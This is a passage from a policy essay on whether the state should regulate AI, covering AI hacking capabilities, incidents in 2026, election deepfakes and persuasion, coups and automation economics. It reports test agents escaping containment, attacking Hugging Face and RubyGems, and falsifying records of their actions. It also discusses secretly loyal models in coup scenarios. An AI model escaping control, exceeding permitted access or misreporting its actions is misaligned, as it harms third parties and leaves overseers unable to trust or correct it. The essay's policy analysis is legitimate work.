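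The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the model independently and published the results in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. In one kind of test, a model has to break into a small practice system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos Preview succeeded on 73 percent of the expert-level tasks, none of which any model could do before April 2025. In the other kind, a model has to take over a simulated network, called a "range", through many linked steps. One range imitates a company's network and has 32 steps, which AISI thinks would take a human about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model.

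AISI's test network had no defenders watching it, and the model wasn't penalized for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once inside, but said it couldn't tell whether the model would succeed against a well-defended one. A month later, a newer version completed the attack on the same test network in six of ten attempts. It also completed the attack on a second test network, which no earlier model had done, in three of ten (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*).

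In November 2025, AISI estimated that models' cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months, or nearly tripling each year. By February 2026 it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months, which is almost a sixfold rise in a year. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend, though AISI didn't know whether this was a one-off jump (The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*).

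### Attacks without an attacker

In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills escaped the test environment and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* reports that there were about 1,200 agents, 700 of which took part in the attack. Some agents falsified records of their actions. The model mainly responsible was an internal one that OpenAI never intended to release, so a rule that applied only at release would not have covered it.

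LawAI describes two other incidents that came to light later. In May, OpenAI's agents flooded RubyGems, a public library of code for the Ruby programming language, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' login details. In June, an Australian government health portal was breached. Martin writes that models from Google, Anthropic and Meta also reached real systems during security tests over the summer, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords.

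The known damage is modest. The Hugging Face attack did no physical harm, and LawAI gives no figure for financial losses in any of the three incidents. The incidents matter because nobody had decided to attack these victims, so threatening hackers with prison would not have helped. Amodei, however, wrote in September that he worried such a swarm might be able to take over the whole internet in 6 to 12 months and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage (Boak, 2026, *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails, says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'*). This is hard to treat as an estimate, because getting into one company's systems is much easier than keeping control of millions of networks whose owners are trying to throw you out. Vice President JD Vance suspected a "Trojan horse" in AI companies' requests for regulation.

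### The autumn of 2026

Martin reported on 22 September that software makers were patching at record rates but that nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks. Earlier that month, however, Anthropic had described individual operations it had disrupted, including a Russian-aligned espionage campaign against more than 20 organisations and a hacking-tool workshop run by Chinese undergraduates (Otto, 2026, *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds*).

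The clearest sign of a surge comes from Japan, where businesses have to tell the privacy regulator when intruders have, or may have, obtained personal data. These are the reports of unauthorised access in the Personal Information Protection Commission's *最近の不正アクセスによる個人データの漏えい等の傾向* (2026), with daily averages worked out from them:

| Month in 2026 | Reports | Per day |
|---|---|---|
| April | 166 | 5.5 |
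| May | 163 | 5.3 |
| June | 185 | 6.2 |
| July | 212 | 6.8 |
| August | 235 | 7.6 |
| September | 303 | 10.1 |
| October (to the 16th) | 830 | 51.9 |

The daily rate of breach reports in October was about five times September's. Sixteen days produced two-thirds as many reports as the whole previous fiscal year. Since April, the breaches had exposed the records of about 260 million people, twice Japan's population, though this counts some people several times (Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026)). The organizations affected included an insurer, an airline, and a university and its hospital.

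A company and its contractor may both report the same breach, so one attack on a popular supplier can produce many reports. Almost a quarter of October's reports gave no number of people affected. The commission didn't count how many attackers had used AI. *Double Trouble* (2026), an article from the Japanese site Nippon.com, attributes many of the attacks to AI tools, which is plausible given the timing but isn't a measurement.

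On 24 November the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, across several sectors. The attackers used "agentic offensive frameworks", software that directs AI agents through a break-in. Developers originally made these frameworks for penetration testing, in which an organisation pays someone to find its weaknesses by attacking it. The best known is ARTEX, which attackers reportedly used against the European Commission (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*).

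The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency said on 1 December that it had responded to many such incidents at federal agencies, state and local governments and operators of critical infrastructure. *AI hacking frameworks are speeding up cyberattacks* (Otto, 2026) links the frameworks to breaches at the CIA, the US Treasury and the College Board, which runs university entrance exams. Italy's cybersecurity agency reported that agents had compromised large numbers of systems within hours, and that inexperienced attackers were achieving what had rarely been possible without skill and money.

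On 5 December the FBI warned in *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) that such campaigns had been under way worldwide since at least October, against government, law enforcement and other critical sectors. (Under a presidential order, US agencies write "super intelligence" where others write "artificial intelligence".) The FBI named no victims or culprits, as Skinner (2026) notes in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*.

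So far the known harm is mostly stolen data, disruption and the cost of cleaning up. Attacks on physical infrastructure are a more serious worry. US agencies warned in August that attackers were using AI-written scripts to scout and prepare attacks on the small computers that control industrial machinery (PC Gamer's *'This is not a theoretical risk—it is an active threat'*). A month earlier, an attack with signs of Iranian involvement hit the controls of 30 community water systems in Minnesota, according to TechRadar, but it is unclear whether the attackers used AI.

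Some of the rise would probably have happened without AI, since incidents were already increasing before anyone had reported an attack run mainly by AI. The NCSC counted 204 nationally significant incidents in the year to August 2025, more than double the year before (CPO Magazine's *UK NCSC Annual Report*). But a fivefold jump within a month is much steeper than that trend, and agencies in several countries independently described the same tools.

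### Old weaknesses, faster attacks

The NCSC qualified its warning in *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), where Chismon and two colleagues wrote that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel", and that good security practice would prevent nearly everything they had seen. The frameworks are also noisy, which makes them easy to detect for now, though someone could build a quieter one.

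AI adds risk even when the weakness it exploits is old. The dental practice in the example above also had an old weakness, and it was safe because attacking it didn't pay. The NCSC itself says the frameworks help attackers with speed, persistence and cost. But the qualification does show that the victims, or the companies that sold them their software, could have prevented most of the harm with methods they already knew about.

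Horne's explanation is that organisations have got away with "doing tech on the cheap" for decades. That could be negligence, but it could also be sensible, since no company should spend a million dollars to avoid losing a thousand. Whether the state should intervene depends on whether companies are ignoring costs that fall on other people.

### When an externality is too small to matter

The Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre in Virginia, published a sceptical answer to that question before the current AI models existed. *Is There a Cybersecurity Market Failure* accepts that a breach at one firm can hurt others, but calls it "a colossal error" to infer a market failure from that alone. It draws on the economists James Buchanan and William Craig Stubblebine, who pointed out in 1962 that people acting in their own interest may already provide as much of something as everyone else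 would be willing to pay for. For example, a shop that installs good locks to protect its stock also protects the tenants upstairs, who pay nothing. If the locks are already good enough, there is no market failure to correct.

Suppose, for example, that a company would lose $5 million in a breach and its customers would lose $2 million. With no security, the company has a 10 percent chance of a breach each year.

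| Security | Yearly cost | Chance of a breach |
|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 10% |
| Basic | $100,000 | 2% |
| Extended | $200,000 | 1% |

Basic security cuts the chance by eight percentage points, which saves the company 0.08 × $5 million = $400,000 a year. The company buys it for that saving, and its customers get $160,000 of protection free. Extended security would cost another $100,000 and save the company only 0.01 × $5 million = $50,000, so the company doesn't upgrade. Upgrading would also save customers $20,000, but the total benefit of $70,000 is still less than the cost. With basic security, customers still bear an expected loss of $40,000 a year, which is an externality, but forcing the company to upgrade would waste $30,000.

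The result depends on how much outsiders would lose. The upgrade is worth its cost when the total loss from a breach exceeds $10 million, so in this example the externality matters only if outsiders would lose more than $5 million. Below that figure, the Mercatus argument holds and a rule would do more harm than good.

### Hospitals, power grids and AI developers

Hospitals are probably above the line. When ransomware (software that locks up data until the victim pays) shuts down a hospital, the hospital loses revenue and pays for repairs, but patients also miss operations and may die, and neighbouring hospitals have to take its ambulances. Suppose outsiders lose $20 million and everything else stays the same. The upgrade now prevents 0.01 × $25 million = $250,000 of expected harm for $100,000. The hospital still counts only its own $50,000 and declines. A security rule, a subsidy or the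 threat of lawsuits could make the hospital and outsiders better off by a combined $150,000 a year.

If AI triples every chance of a breach, to 30, 6 and 3 percent, the upgrade to extended security saves the hospital 0.03 × $5 million = $150,000, so the hospital buys it without any rule. This supports Mercatus, because a greater danger gives organisations more reason to protect themselves. But outsiders are still worse off, because their expected loss rises from $400,000 (2 percent of $20 million) to $600,000 (3 percent). And if another $100,000 would cut the chance from 3 to 2 percent, the hospital would again refuse to pay, because it would save only $50,000 of its own losses.

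The gap is probably wider still for power grids. In a blackout, a power company loses revenue from the electricity it can't sell, while its customers lose heating, refrigerated food and days of work. The FBI warned in its September 2026 cyber strategy of effects that cascade across industries when ransomware paralyses a company. Governments have long accepted this argument for intervention, and US grid operators already have to meet mandatory security standards. The practical question is whether those standards are strict enough now that attacks are cheap to launch, and tightening them wouldn't require a law about AI.

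The Mercatus argument is weakest for developers whose agents harm other people. It relies on self-protection also protecting others, as the shop's locks do, but a developer that stops its agents from escaping mostly protects strangers. Suppose better containment costs $2 million and cuts the chance of an escape from 5 percent to 1 percent. An escape would cost the developer $10 million in embarrassment and lost business, and would cost others $100 million. The developer's expected saving is 0.04 × $10 million = $400,000, and the others' is $4 million. A developer that considers only profit won't pay for the containment, although the total benefit is more than double the cost.

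This doesn't settle the matter, because a company's reputation may be worth far more than $10 million, and a victim like Hugging Face can find out who attacked it and sue. But a victim can sue only if it knows about the attack. LawAI reports that OpenAI told European regulators about Hugging Face but not about RubyGems, and has not said whether it told them about the Australian portal. California's SB 53 would have helped little, because it generally requires a report on loss of control only if somebody dies or is injured.

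### Rules on AI or rules on software?

The attacks of autumn 2026 are a better argument for improving software security than for regulating AI models. Better security also works against human hackers, and it doesn't require anyone to predict what the next model can do. There is also a recognisable market failure, because buyers can't easily see how secure a program is and so have little reason to pay extra for a safer one. Whitehouse wrote in 2025 that the industry knows how to build secure products but lacks enough commercial incentive to do so. Martin reports that the UK government plans to consult on making technology companies liable for breaches caused by insecure products. The government is also spending £70 million on a centre that will use AI to find flaws across the economy, after a pilot on government networks found hundreds of potential problems.

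But market failure can't be the whole explanation, because attackers also got into the CIA and the US Treasury, which don't maximise profits. A government that struggles to protect its own computers may not be good at telling hospitals how to protect theirs. This is a reason to prefer measures that require little expertise from officials, such as liability or payments for finding flaws, over detailed technical rules.

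Restrictions on AI models would have missed much of the autumn surge. The NCSC blames the surge on free frameworks combined with either cheap open models, which anyone can download, or illegally resold access to commercial models. The host of ARTEX's code took it down on 8 October, but a scan of the internet up to late November found 8,427 exposed ARTEX control panels, 7,596 of which first appeared after the takedown (ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026)). Some belong to researchers, but the removal clearly didn't stop ARTEX from spreading. Checks on who buys access to commercial models might hinder the illegal resellers but would do nothing about open models.

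The NCSC's reassurance may not last, because it describes the tools attackers had in November. One week later, the agency published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). Two models had just beaten the hardest range AISI has built, even though its designers hadn't planted any flaws for them to find (KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026)). Good practice works well against known weaknesses, but nobody can patch a flaw that only the attacker has discovered. The NCSC now advises organisations to put fewer systems on the internet and to patch within hours, which many small ones will find very hard.

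This creates a narrower case for rules on the most capable models. If a model can find previously unknown flaws, defenders benefit greatly from using it first, even by a few months. Anthropic voluntarily gave some defenders that head start with Mythos Preview, but a competitor that is losing customers might not. Rules requiring developers to test models for hacking ability before release, and to delay general access when the results are alarming, would make the head start dependable. The benefit would be temporary, since open models may later reach the same level, so its value depends on how many flaws defenders fix in the meantime.

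## Does AI threaten elections and political freedom, and is the state the right body to respond?

Trying to change someone's vote is usually legal, and democracies protect it, so influence alone can't justify state action on AI in politics. People worry about three more specific dangers. AI could deceive voters with deepfakes (realistic fake video, images or audio of real people) or wrong information about how to vote. It could persuade people cheaply, on a scale that used to require large numbers of campaign workers. Or it could help a small group seize or keep power without winning over the public.

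### Deepfakes in 2024 and 2026

In January 2024 a political consultant, Steve Kramer, sent thousands of New Hampshire voters a phone message in an AI imitation of President Biden's voice. The message told them to save their votes for November instead of voting in the Democratic primary. Biden won the primary easily. The Federal Communications Commission fined Kramer $6 million under existing rules against faking caller ID, although a jury later acquitted him of criminal charges.

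Many people had expected far more of this. After the elections, Narayanan and Kapoor reviewed 78 uses of AI that WIRED magazine had collected from that year's campaigns worldwide. Half were not meant to deceive. Some Venezuelan journalists, for instance, used AI newsreaders so that the government couldn't punish the people behind the reports. Most of the deceptive content would have been cheap to make without AI, by editing a clip or putting a false caption on a photograph, so the marginal risk was small. Brown (2025), in *AI Isn't Destabilizing Elections*, took this as a sign that the fears may have been overblown. Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don’t Panic (Yet)*, reviewed the evidence on 2024 and concluded that traditional sources of influence had overshadowed AI.

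Video tools have improved a lot since then, and campaigns have become more willing to use them. CyberScoop reported in 2026 that political campaigns were using deepfakes of their opponents. In an early example from October 2025, the Republican committee for Senate elections posted an AI-generated video of Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate. It is hard to say whether the video counts as a lie, because Schumer had spoken the words to a news outlet, though never on camera, and the video had a small label identifying it as AI-generated.

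Nobody seems to have measured yet whether such videos changed any votes in the November 2026 midterms. Simon thinks AI is unlikely to shape election results soon but could steadily erode trust in institutions (*AI is persuasive, but that’s not the real problem for democracy*). US election officials share this concern, according to survey data described in *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026). But Americans were losing trust in their elections well before deepfakes, so it would be hard to tell how much AI has added to the decline.

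### Wrong answers about voting

Chatbots can also mislead voters without anyone intending it. Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* reported in 2024 on a test of chatbots in which a majority of the testers rated about half of the answers inaccurate. Answers from Meta's Llama 2 included the claim that Californians could vote by text message, which no US state allows.

Chatbots did better in 2026 but were still unreliable. Innovating for the Public Good and Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, reported on a test in which seven AI services were asked questions taken from popular Google searches. In October, 13.9 percent of the answers on voting logistics were wrong or outdated, and 5.9 percent could have caused a voter to miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step. Claude gave wrong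 or outdated answers one time in three, Microsoft's Copilot one in four and ChatGPT one in ten.

The test also included questions about candidates and their policies. Across all the questions, 5.1 percent of answers contained a clear factual error, and 10.9 percent contained a clear error or a misleading claim. Accuracy varied more between chatbots than between questions, and Claude and Copilot together produced three-quarters of the clear errors.

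Other tests had mixed results. Kevin Greene, a Princeton researcher whose audit Bode and Groome summarise, found that AI answers about when, where and how to vote were accurate about 92 to 95 percent of the time. Schaul and Duncan (2026) tested a harder task for the Washington Post in *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides*. They had six chatbots write more than 3,000 guides covering every US county and found frequent mistakes. ChatGPT listed a Senate race in Missouri that didn't exist. The chatbots often relied on websites that were wrong and seemed to be partly AI-written.

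The harm from misleading answers depends partly on how many people ask chatbots about voting. In a Pew survey, 8 percent of US adults said they had used a chatbot for information about the 2026 election. If each of them had asked one question about voting logistics, and 5.9 percent of the answers had been misleading, about five adults in every thousand would have received a misleading answer. In a different survey, two in five Americans said they had used AI to look up election information, which would raise the figure to about 24 in a thousand. Many of these people would have noticed the mistake or would not have voted anyway. The errors don't obviously favour either party, so they are more likely to deprive individuals of their vote than to change a result. But they may affect some groups more than others. The services failed to answer 32 percent of voting questions in Spanish, compared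 with 14 percent of the same questions in English.

A fair assessment of chatbots compares them with the sources voters would otherwise have used. Yamil Velez, a political scientist at Columbia University, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that most voters wouldn't spend hours researching at the county clerk's office. A year earlier he would have recommended an internet search over a chatbot, but he had become less sure as chatbots improved.

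### How persuasive is AI?

Persuasion is a separate worry because it can work with true statements. Two large sets of experiments on it came out in December 2025. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek et al., 2025, Nature), chatbots argued for a candidate in a real national election. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin et al., 2025, Science) tested 19 models on 707 British political issues. Participants in both studies rated their views before and after a conversation.

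| Experiment | Participants | Average shift, on a 100-point scale |
|---|---|---|
| US, pro-Harris chatbot and likely Trump voters | 2,306 (both US rows) | 3.9 |
| US, pro-Trump chatbot and likely Harris voters | | 1.5 |
| Canada, voters opposed to the chatbot's candidate | 1,530 | about 10 |
| Poland, voters opposed to the chatbot's candidate | 2,118 | about 10 |
| UK, political issues, all participants | 76,977 | 9.4 |

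Waldron's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (2026) reports that even the 3.9 points is about four times the effect of traditional advertisements in the 2016 and 2020 US elections. About a third of the US effect remained after a month, as did between 36 and 42 percent of GPT-4o's effect in the UK, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Studies show AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025).

The chatbots persuaded people mostly by giving them a lot of information. Hackenburg and colleagues told the models to use one of eight strategies, including storytelling and appeals to the listener's moral values. Telling them to provide facts and evidence worked best, and was 27 percent more persuasive than just telling them to be persuasive. Tailoring the argument to the individual, which many people fear, added less than one point.

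The models also became less accurate as they produced more facts. With the information strategy, 62 percent of the claims from one version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78 percent under the other strategies. Lying doesn't seem to have made the models more persuasive, because one that the researchers told to make things up was no more effective. The models probably ran out of good evidence and kept making claims. In all three countries of the Nature experiments, chatbots arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims, even though the researchers had told them to stick to facts.

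Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with skilled people in a newer set of experiments, reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. They recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, let them choose the topics, paid them to prepare and offered prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters shifted opinions by 8.3 points, and the AI shifted them by 4.6 points more. AI also outperformed professional fundraisers. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, and compared with a neutral chat, AI raised donations by 21 pence and the fundraisers by 7 pence.

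The AI's advantage came from speed and volume. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had been practising against it. Readers were also very bad at noticing false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with whether readers felt their partner had made things up.

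But when the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect among those who answered had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

### Getting voters to listen

In all these experiments, people were paid to sit through a conversation about politics, but campaigns rarely get that much attention. Simon and Altay, with the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier, argued in *Misinformation Reloaded?* (2023) that the supply of misleading content was never the main limit on its influence. The internet already holds more of it than anyone could read, and most people don't go looking for it. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) extends the argument to persuasion, predicting that most people will still see relatively little political news even if they use AI heavily.

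The best field evidence supports them. Velez (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups. The first used a chatbot that secretly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of secret persuasion had little effect on people's views. People usually ask chatbots about other things, and a chatbot that kept bringing up tax policy would soon annoy them.

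This result is more relevant to real elections than the larger effects from the survey experiments, but Velez tested only a chatbot that waited for an opening. An AI agent that texts voters for a campaign or argues with them on social media can start the conversation itself, and Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that campaigns and covert influence operations already use agents this way.

Suppose one campaign got 2 percent of voters into a conversation like the ones in the American experiment. About one in 25 participants changed which candidate they said they would vote for, so the campaign might move roughly 0.08 percent of voters. That would change very few elections, although it is well above the margin in Florida in 2000, when 537 votes out of nearly six million decided the presidency. If both campaigns did it, the effects would partly cancel out. Persily (2026), in *Misunderstanding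 AI’s Democracy Problem*, points out that AI helps foreign intelligence services write propaganda in languages their staff don't speak, but also helps challengers who can't afford a professional campaign.

The companies that build chatbots could have more influence than any campaign, since they already have the audience. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that a developer could tilt a contest by choosing which positions its models will argue for, even if both sides had equal access to the models. When AISI's *How do AI models persuade?* was published alongside the *Science* paper, there was little evidence of anyone using AI for malicious persuasion at scale. But a subtle bias in a popular chatbot would be hard to spot, because each user sees only their own conversations.

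### What the First Amendment allows

In the United States, these harms are harder to regulate than the biological and cyber ones because the First Amendment protects political speech more strongly than almost anything else. A law that restricts speech because of its content usually survives only if it serves a compelling interest and no less restrictive measure would work. Falsehood alone doesn't justify a restriction. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law against lying about military medals. The government can punish fraud and defamation, but those involve a specific harm to somebody, such as lost money or a ruined reputation.

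California tested these limits in 2024 with two laws on election deepfakes. One let people sue over deceptive AI-generated election content, and exempted parody only if it carried a label. Christopher Kohls, who had parodied a Kamala Harris campaign advertisement, challenged the law. The label had to be as large as the biggest text in the video, so it would have filled his screen. A federal judge blocked most of the law before the election, reasoning that voters and rival campaigns could answer false speech with more speech. He struck it down in 2025. The other law required large platforms to remove or label such content. The same judge struck it down because a federal statute shields platforms from liability for what their users post.

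Even in countries whose constitutions allow such laws, somebody has to decide what is deceptive, and that person works for a government whose members want to be re-elected. Ohio had this problem without AI. A state commission could hear complaints about false campaign statements. In 2010 a congressman complained about an anti-abortion group's planned billboard attacking his vote on health care, and a panel of the commission found probable cause a few weeks before the election. The billboard never went up, and a federal appeals court struck down the law only in 2016. The Schumer video would have been even harder to judge because it paired genuine words with a fake image.

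### Narrower remedies

The rules for voting are an exception, because nobody seriously disputes the date of an election. The Supreme Court wrote in 2018 that it did not doubt states may ban messages intended to mislead voters about voting requirements and procedures. Such a narrow ban would cover a call like Kramer's if the call gave a false voting date, whether or not the caller used AI.

A ban on intentional lies does not address chatbots' unintentional errors. To reduce these, election offices could publish deadlines, polling places and candidate lists in a form that AI companies can easily use. This is a natural job for the state because the information is a public good and election offices are the authoritative source. It would cost little and restrict nobody. States United Democracy Center's *What Voters Deserve From AI* (2026) describes how private groups are already trying to fill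 the gap. OpenAI and Anthropic had partnerships to supply their chatbots with trusted election information, but the Washington Post still found significant errors. Good data probably won't be enough unless companies also make their chatbots use it, or send voters to the official website when an answer is uncertain.

Disclosure rules are another option that doesn't require officials to judge what is true. Labeling messages from an AI would help against impersonation, but it would do little about persuasion. Everyone in the two sets of 2025 experiments knew they were talking to an AI, and it still persuaded them.

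Telling people who is behind a message may be more useful. US law already requires many political advertisements to name their sponsor, and the Supreme Court upheld such requirements in *Citizens United* (2010), the same decision that freed companies to spend money on campaigns. A similar rule could require a chatbot to disclose when a campaign has paid for it or when its developer has instructed it to favour a candidate. Users can't see those instructions, which creates an information asymmetry. Courts might still object to the second requirement, because a developer could argue that its instructions are editorial choices, like a newspaper's.

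A foreign intelligence service would ignore both rules. Rules that cover only the largest developers wouldn't stop it either. Hackenburg and colleagues took a small model that anyone can download and made it at least as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o by adding a program that picked the most persuasive of a dozen possible replies. Outside researchers can already check chatbots from the companies with the biggest audiences for bias by asking them to argue each side of the same question and comparing the answers. Governments could fund this work without controlling its findings.

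### Seizing power with fewer people

The most serious political danger is that AI could help someone seize power without changing anyone's mind. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) point out in *AI-Enabled Coups* that nobody can take over a country alone. A would-be dictator needs soldiers, police and officials, and any of them can refuse. When Soviet hardliners tried to take control in Moscow in August 1991, an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within days. If AI systems could do the work of soldiers, police and officials, plotters would no longer need their consent.

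Suppose a coup needs the cooperation of 20 commanders, and each has a 20 percent chance of refusing. The chance that all of them agree is 0.8 to the power of 20, or about 1 percent. If AI reduces the number of commanders needed to three, the chance rises to 51 percent. This calculation assumes that each commander decides independently, whereas real commanders watch one another and tend to switch sides together. But the example shows why even partial automation of an army or police force could matter.

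Davidson and colleagues describe several ways this could happen. A head of government could replace officials with AI systems that obey the leader instead of the law. Someone inside an AI company could secretly train a model to serve them, and it might still do so after the army or other developers started using it. Or a few people could have sole access to models that are far better than anyone else's at strategy, hacking or weapons design. The same tools could help an elected government entrench itself more gradually. Reading every citizen's messages used to require an enormous secret police, and AI could do much of that work.

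This argument is about the future, and researchers haven't tested it in experiments as they have tested persuasion. Today's AI can't patrol a street, and a government would need years to build enough robots to replace an army. Opponents of a coup would also have AI. Elected leaders have dismantled democracies with the help of human officials, so it is hard to know how much risk AI adds. Surveillance is the most immediate part of the danger, because it needs only software and data that many governments already hold.

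The state may itself be the threat to political freedom, though the usual case for intervention treats it as the protector. The useful intervention would therefore often be a limit on government. Legislatures could require that military and police AI systems refuse illegal orders, that no single official can change their instructions, and that courts and lawmakers can inspect records of what the systems did. They could also restrict mass surveillance by AI and the domestic use of autonomous weapons that Amodei wants to prohibit. These laws would be easier to pass before any leader has the tools, while neither party knows whom the limits will bind first. Another reason to adopt them early is that they would be easy to ignore if courts and legislatures had already lost their independence.

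Limiting government wouldn't be enough, because the plotters could also work at an AI company. Davidson and colleagues therefore want outside audits for hidden loyalties, along with strong security against insiders who tamper with a model. A state is better placed than a company's customers to insist on both. But officials who gain access to a company's best models could misuse them, and they could use audits to pressure the company for favours. Rules that hold back powerful models so that defenders can use them first have the same problem. If only the executive branch and one company have such a model, the rule creates the exclusive access that Davidson and colleagues fear. Giving early access to several competing companies and to the legislature's technical experts would reduce that risk, though it would also give thieves more places to steal the model from.

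## Do AI's effects on jobs and markets call for government action?

A worker who loses her job to AI may suffer more than most victims of a data breach, but the economic case for protecting her is harder to make. Her employer or customers have found a cheaper way to get the work done. Nobody has broken into anything or deceived anyone, and governments don't usually shield people from competition.

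### Why a lost job is not a market failure by itself

Suppose a translator charges $100 for a document and could earn $60 in the same time at her next best job. An AI service then offers the translation for $10, which is what it costs to supply. The client saves $90, while the translator takes the other job and loses $40. Together they gain $50, so the client could cover her whole loss and still benefit, although nothing obliges him to. Economists call a loss like hers, caused by a change in prices, a pecuniary externality.

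If the translator can't find other work, she loses $100 and the client still gains only $90, so the switch wastes $10. In a smoothly working market, she would charge $9 rather than sit idle, and the client would stay with her. She would be very poor, which many people would call unfair, but nothing would be wasted. AI can cause a market failure only if something blocks such bargains or gives people the wrong prices.

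### Workers who can't borrow

One possible obstacle is a lack of credit. A displaced worker's income usually drops at once and then partly recovers over several years, as she retrains or changes occupation. She would like to borrow against the later income, but banks rarely lend to unemployed people based on a job they don't have yet. She also can't buy insurance against her occupation being automated.

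Beraja and Zorzi (2024) show in *Inefficient Automation* that firms automate too fast when affected workers cannot borrow. Suppose a worker would give up $1,500 in five years for $1,000 today, and savers would lend her the $1,000 for a repayment of $1,200. Both sides would gain from the loan, but she cannot get it. Slower automation can partly substitute for the loan because it keeps her wages higher in the early years, when she is short of money, though it lowers incomes later. Firms weigh present against future profits at the market interest rate, so they ignore how badly she needs the early income.

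Beraja and Zorzi fitted a model to changes in US occupational wages since 1980. In that model, the best tax on automation starts at about 5 percent, rises to 7 percent over a decade and falls to roughly zero by year 25. The tax lengthens the half-life of automation, roughly the time until half of the automation has happened, from 16 years to 22. Workers in automated occupations gain the equivalent of 0.80 percent more consumption, while other workers lose 0.19 percent and new generations lose 0.08 percent. The overall gain is 0.20 percent.

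That gain is small and uncertain, since a 2022 working paper by Beraja and Zorzi put it at 4 percent. In the simpler, theoretical version of the model, a tax combined with programmes that help workers move can leave nobody worse off. In the version fitted to data, some people lose, so the result depends on how one adds up different people's gains and losses.

The tax is also a second-best measure, because a government that could get enough money to displaced workers when they needed it would have no reason to slow automation. Beraja and Zorzi doubt that this is realistic, because delivering the same benefit through wage supplements would cost about $20,000 per affected worker. The total would be far more than the United States budgets for workers displaced by foreign trade.

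### Taxes that favour machines

Taxes can lead a firm to replace a worker with a machine even when the machine uses more resources. Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo (2020), in *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?*, calculated that the United States taxed labour at an effective rate of 25.5 to 33.5 percent. It taxed software and equipment at about 20 percent in 2000, 10 percent in the 2010s and 5 percent after the 2017 reforms.

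Suppose a clerk would do a job for $700 in take-home pay. With a 30 percent tax, the employer pays $1,000. Software that does the same job uses $880 of resources and costs $920 after a lighter tax. The firm saves $80 by buying the software, but the government collects $260 less in tax. The country as a whole loses $180, because the software uses $880 of resources to free up $700 worth of the clerk's time.

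Acemoglu and colleagues mainly recommend changing the general tax rates to 18 percent on labour and 27 percent on capital, which in their model would raise employment by about 4 percent. With those rates, they find no reason for a separate tax on automation. If the general rates can't change, they recommend an automation tax of about 10 percent, so that firms automate only where the saving is larger than that. The tax would stop the firm in the example from automating, since it saves only 8 percent, and in the model it raises employment by 1.14 percent. Even the full reform of labour and capital taxes would improve welfare by only 0.38 percent of consumption.

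The result depends heavily on how much investment falls when taxes rise. Acemoglu and colleagues assumed that capital grows by 0.67 percent for each 1 percent increase in the share of returns that investors keep. Zwick (2020), in *Discussion of "Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?"*, pointed to an earlier estimate of 6 to 14. If the higher figures are right, the best tax on capital is much lower and the bias may largely disappear. Watson, in *Increasing the Tax Burden on Capital Investment and Automation Hurts Workers*, opposes raising taxes on capital at all. The usual argument is that better equipment helps workers produce more and so earn more. Cutting payroll taxes would reduce the bias without discouraging investment, but the government would have to replace the lost revenue.

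### Layoffs and training

Employers also ignore some of the costs of layoffs, because other people pay for part of the unemployment benefits. US states charge employers more for unemployment insurance if they have laid off more people, but they cap the rate. Raising the cap would be a fairly simple correction. However, it wouldn't stop firms from cutting jobs by not hiring, and it might discourage hiring, because laying off a new employee later could cost more.

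Lost training may be a bigger problem if firms stop hiring juniors. A junior accountant learns for years partly at her employer's expense, and may then take her skills to a competitor. Every firm would therefore prefer to hire experienced people trained elsewhere. If AI does the simple tasks that used to cover the cost of a junior, firms may all hire fewer juniors and find ten years later that there are too few seniors. This would be an externality, but its size is unknown.

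### Concentration and financial instability

Training a frontier model is expensive, but serving one more customer costs little. If training costs $1 billion, a company with 100 million customers has to recover $10 from each, while a company with 10 million has to recover $100. Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, warn that such economies of scale could let a few firms dominate the market and then overcharge. They also worry about vertical integration, in which one company controls several stages of production. Economic Policy's *AI monopolies*, a summary of their work, mentions chips, data and consumer products. For example, a chip maker that owned an AI developer could keep rival developers short of chips.

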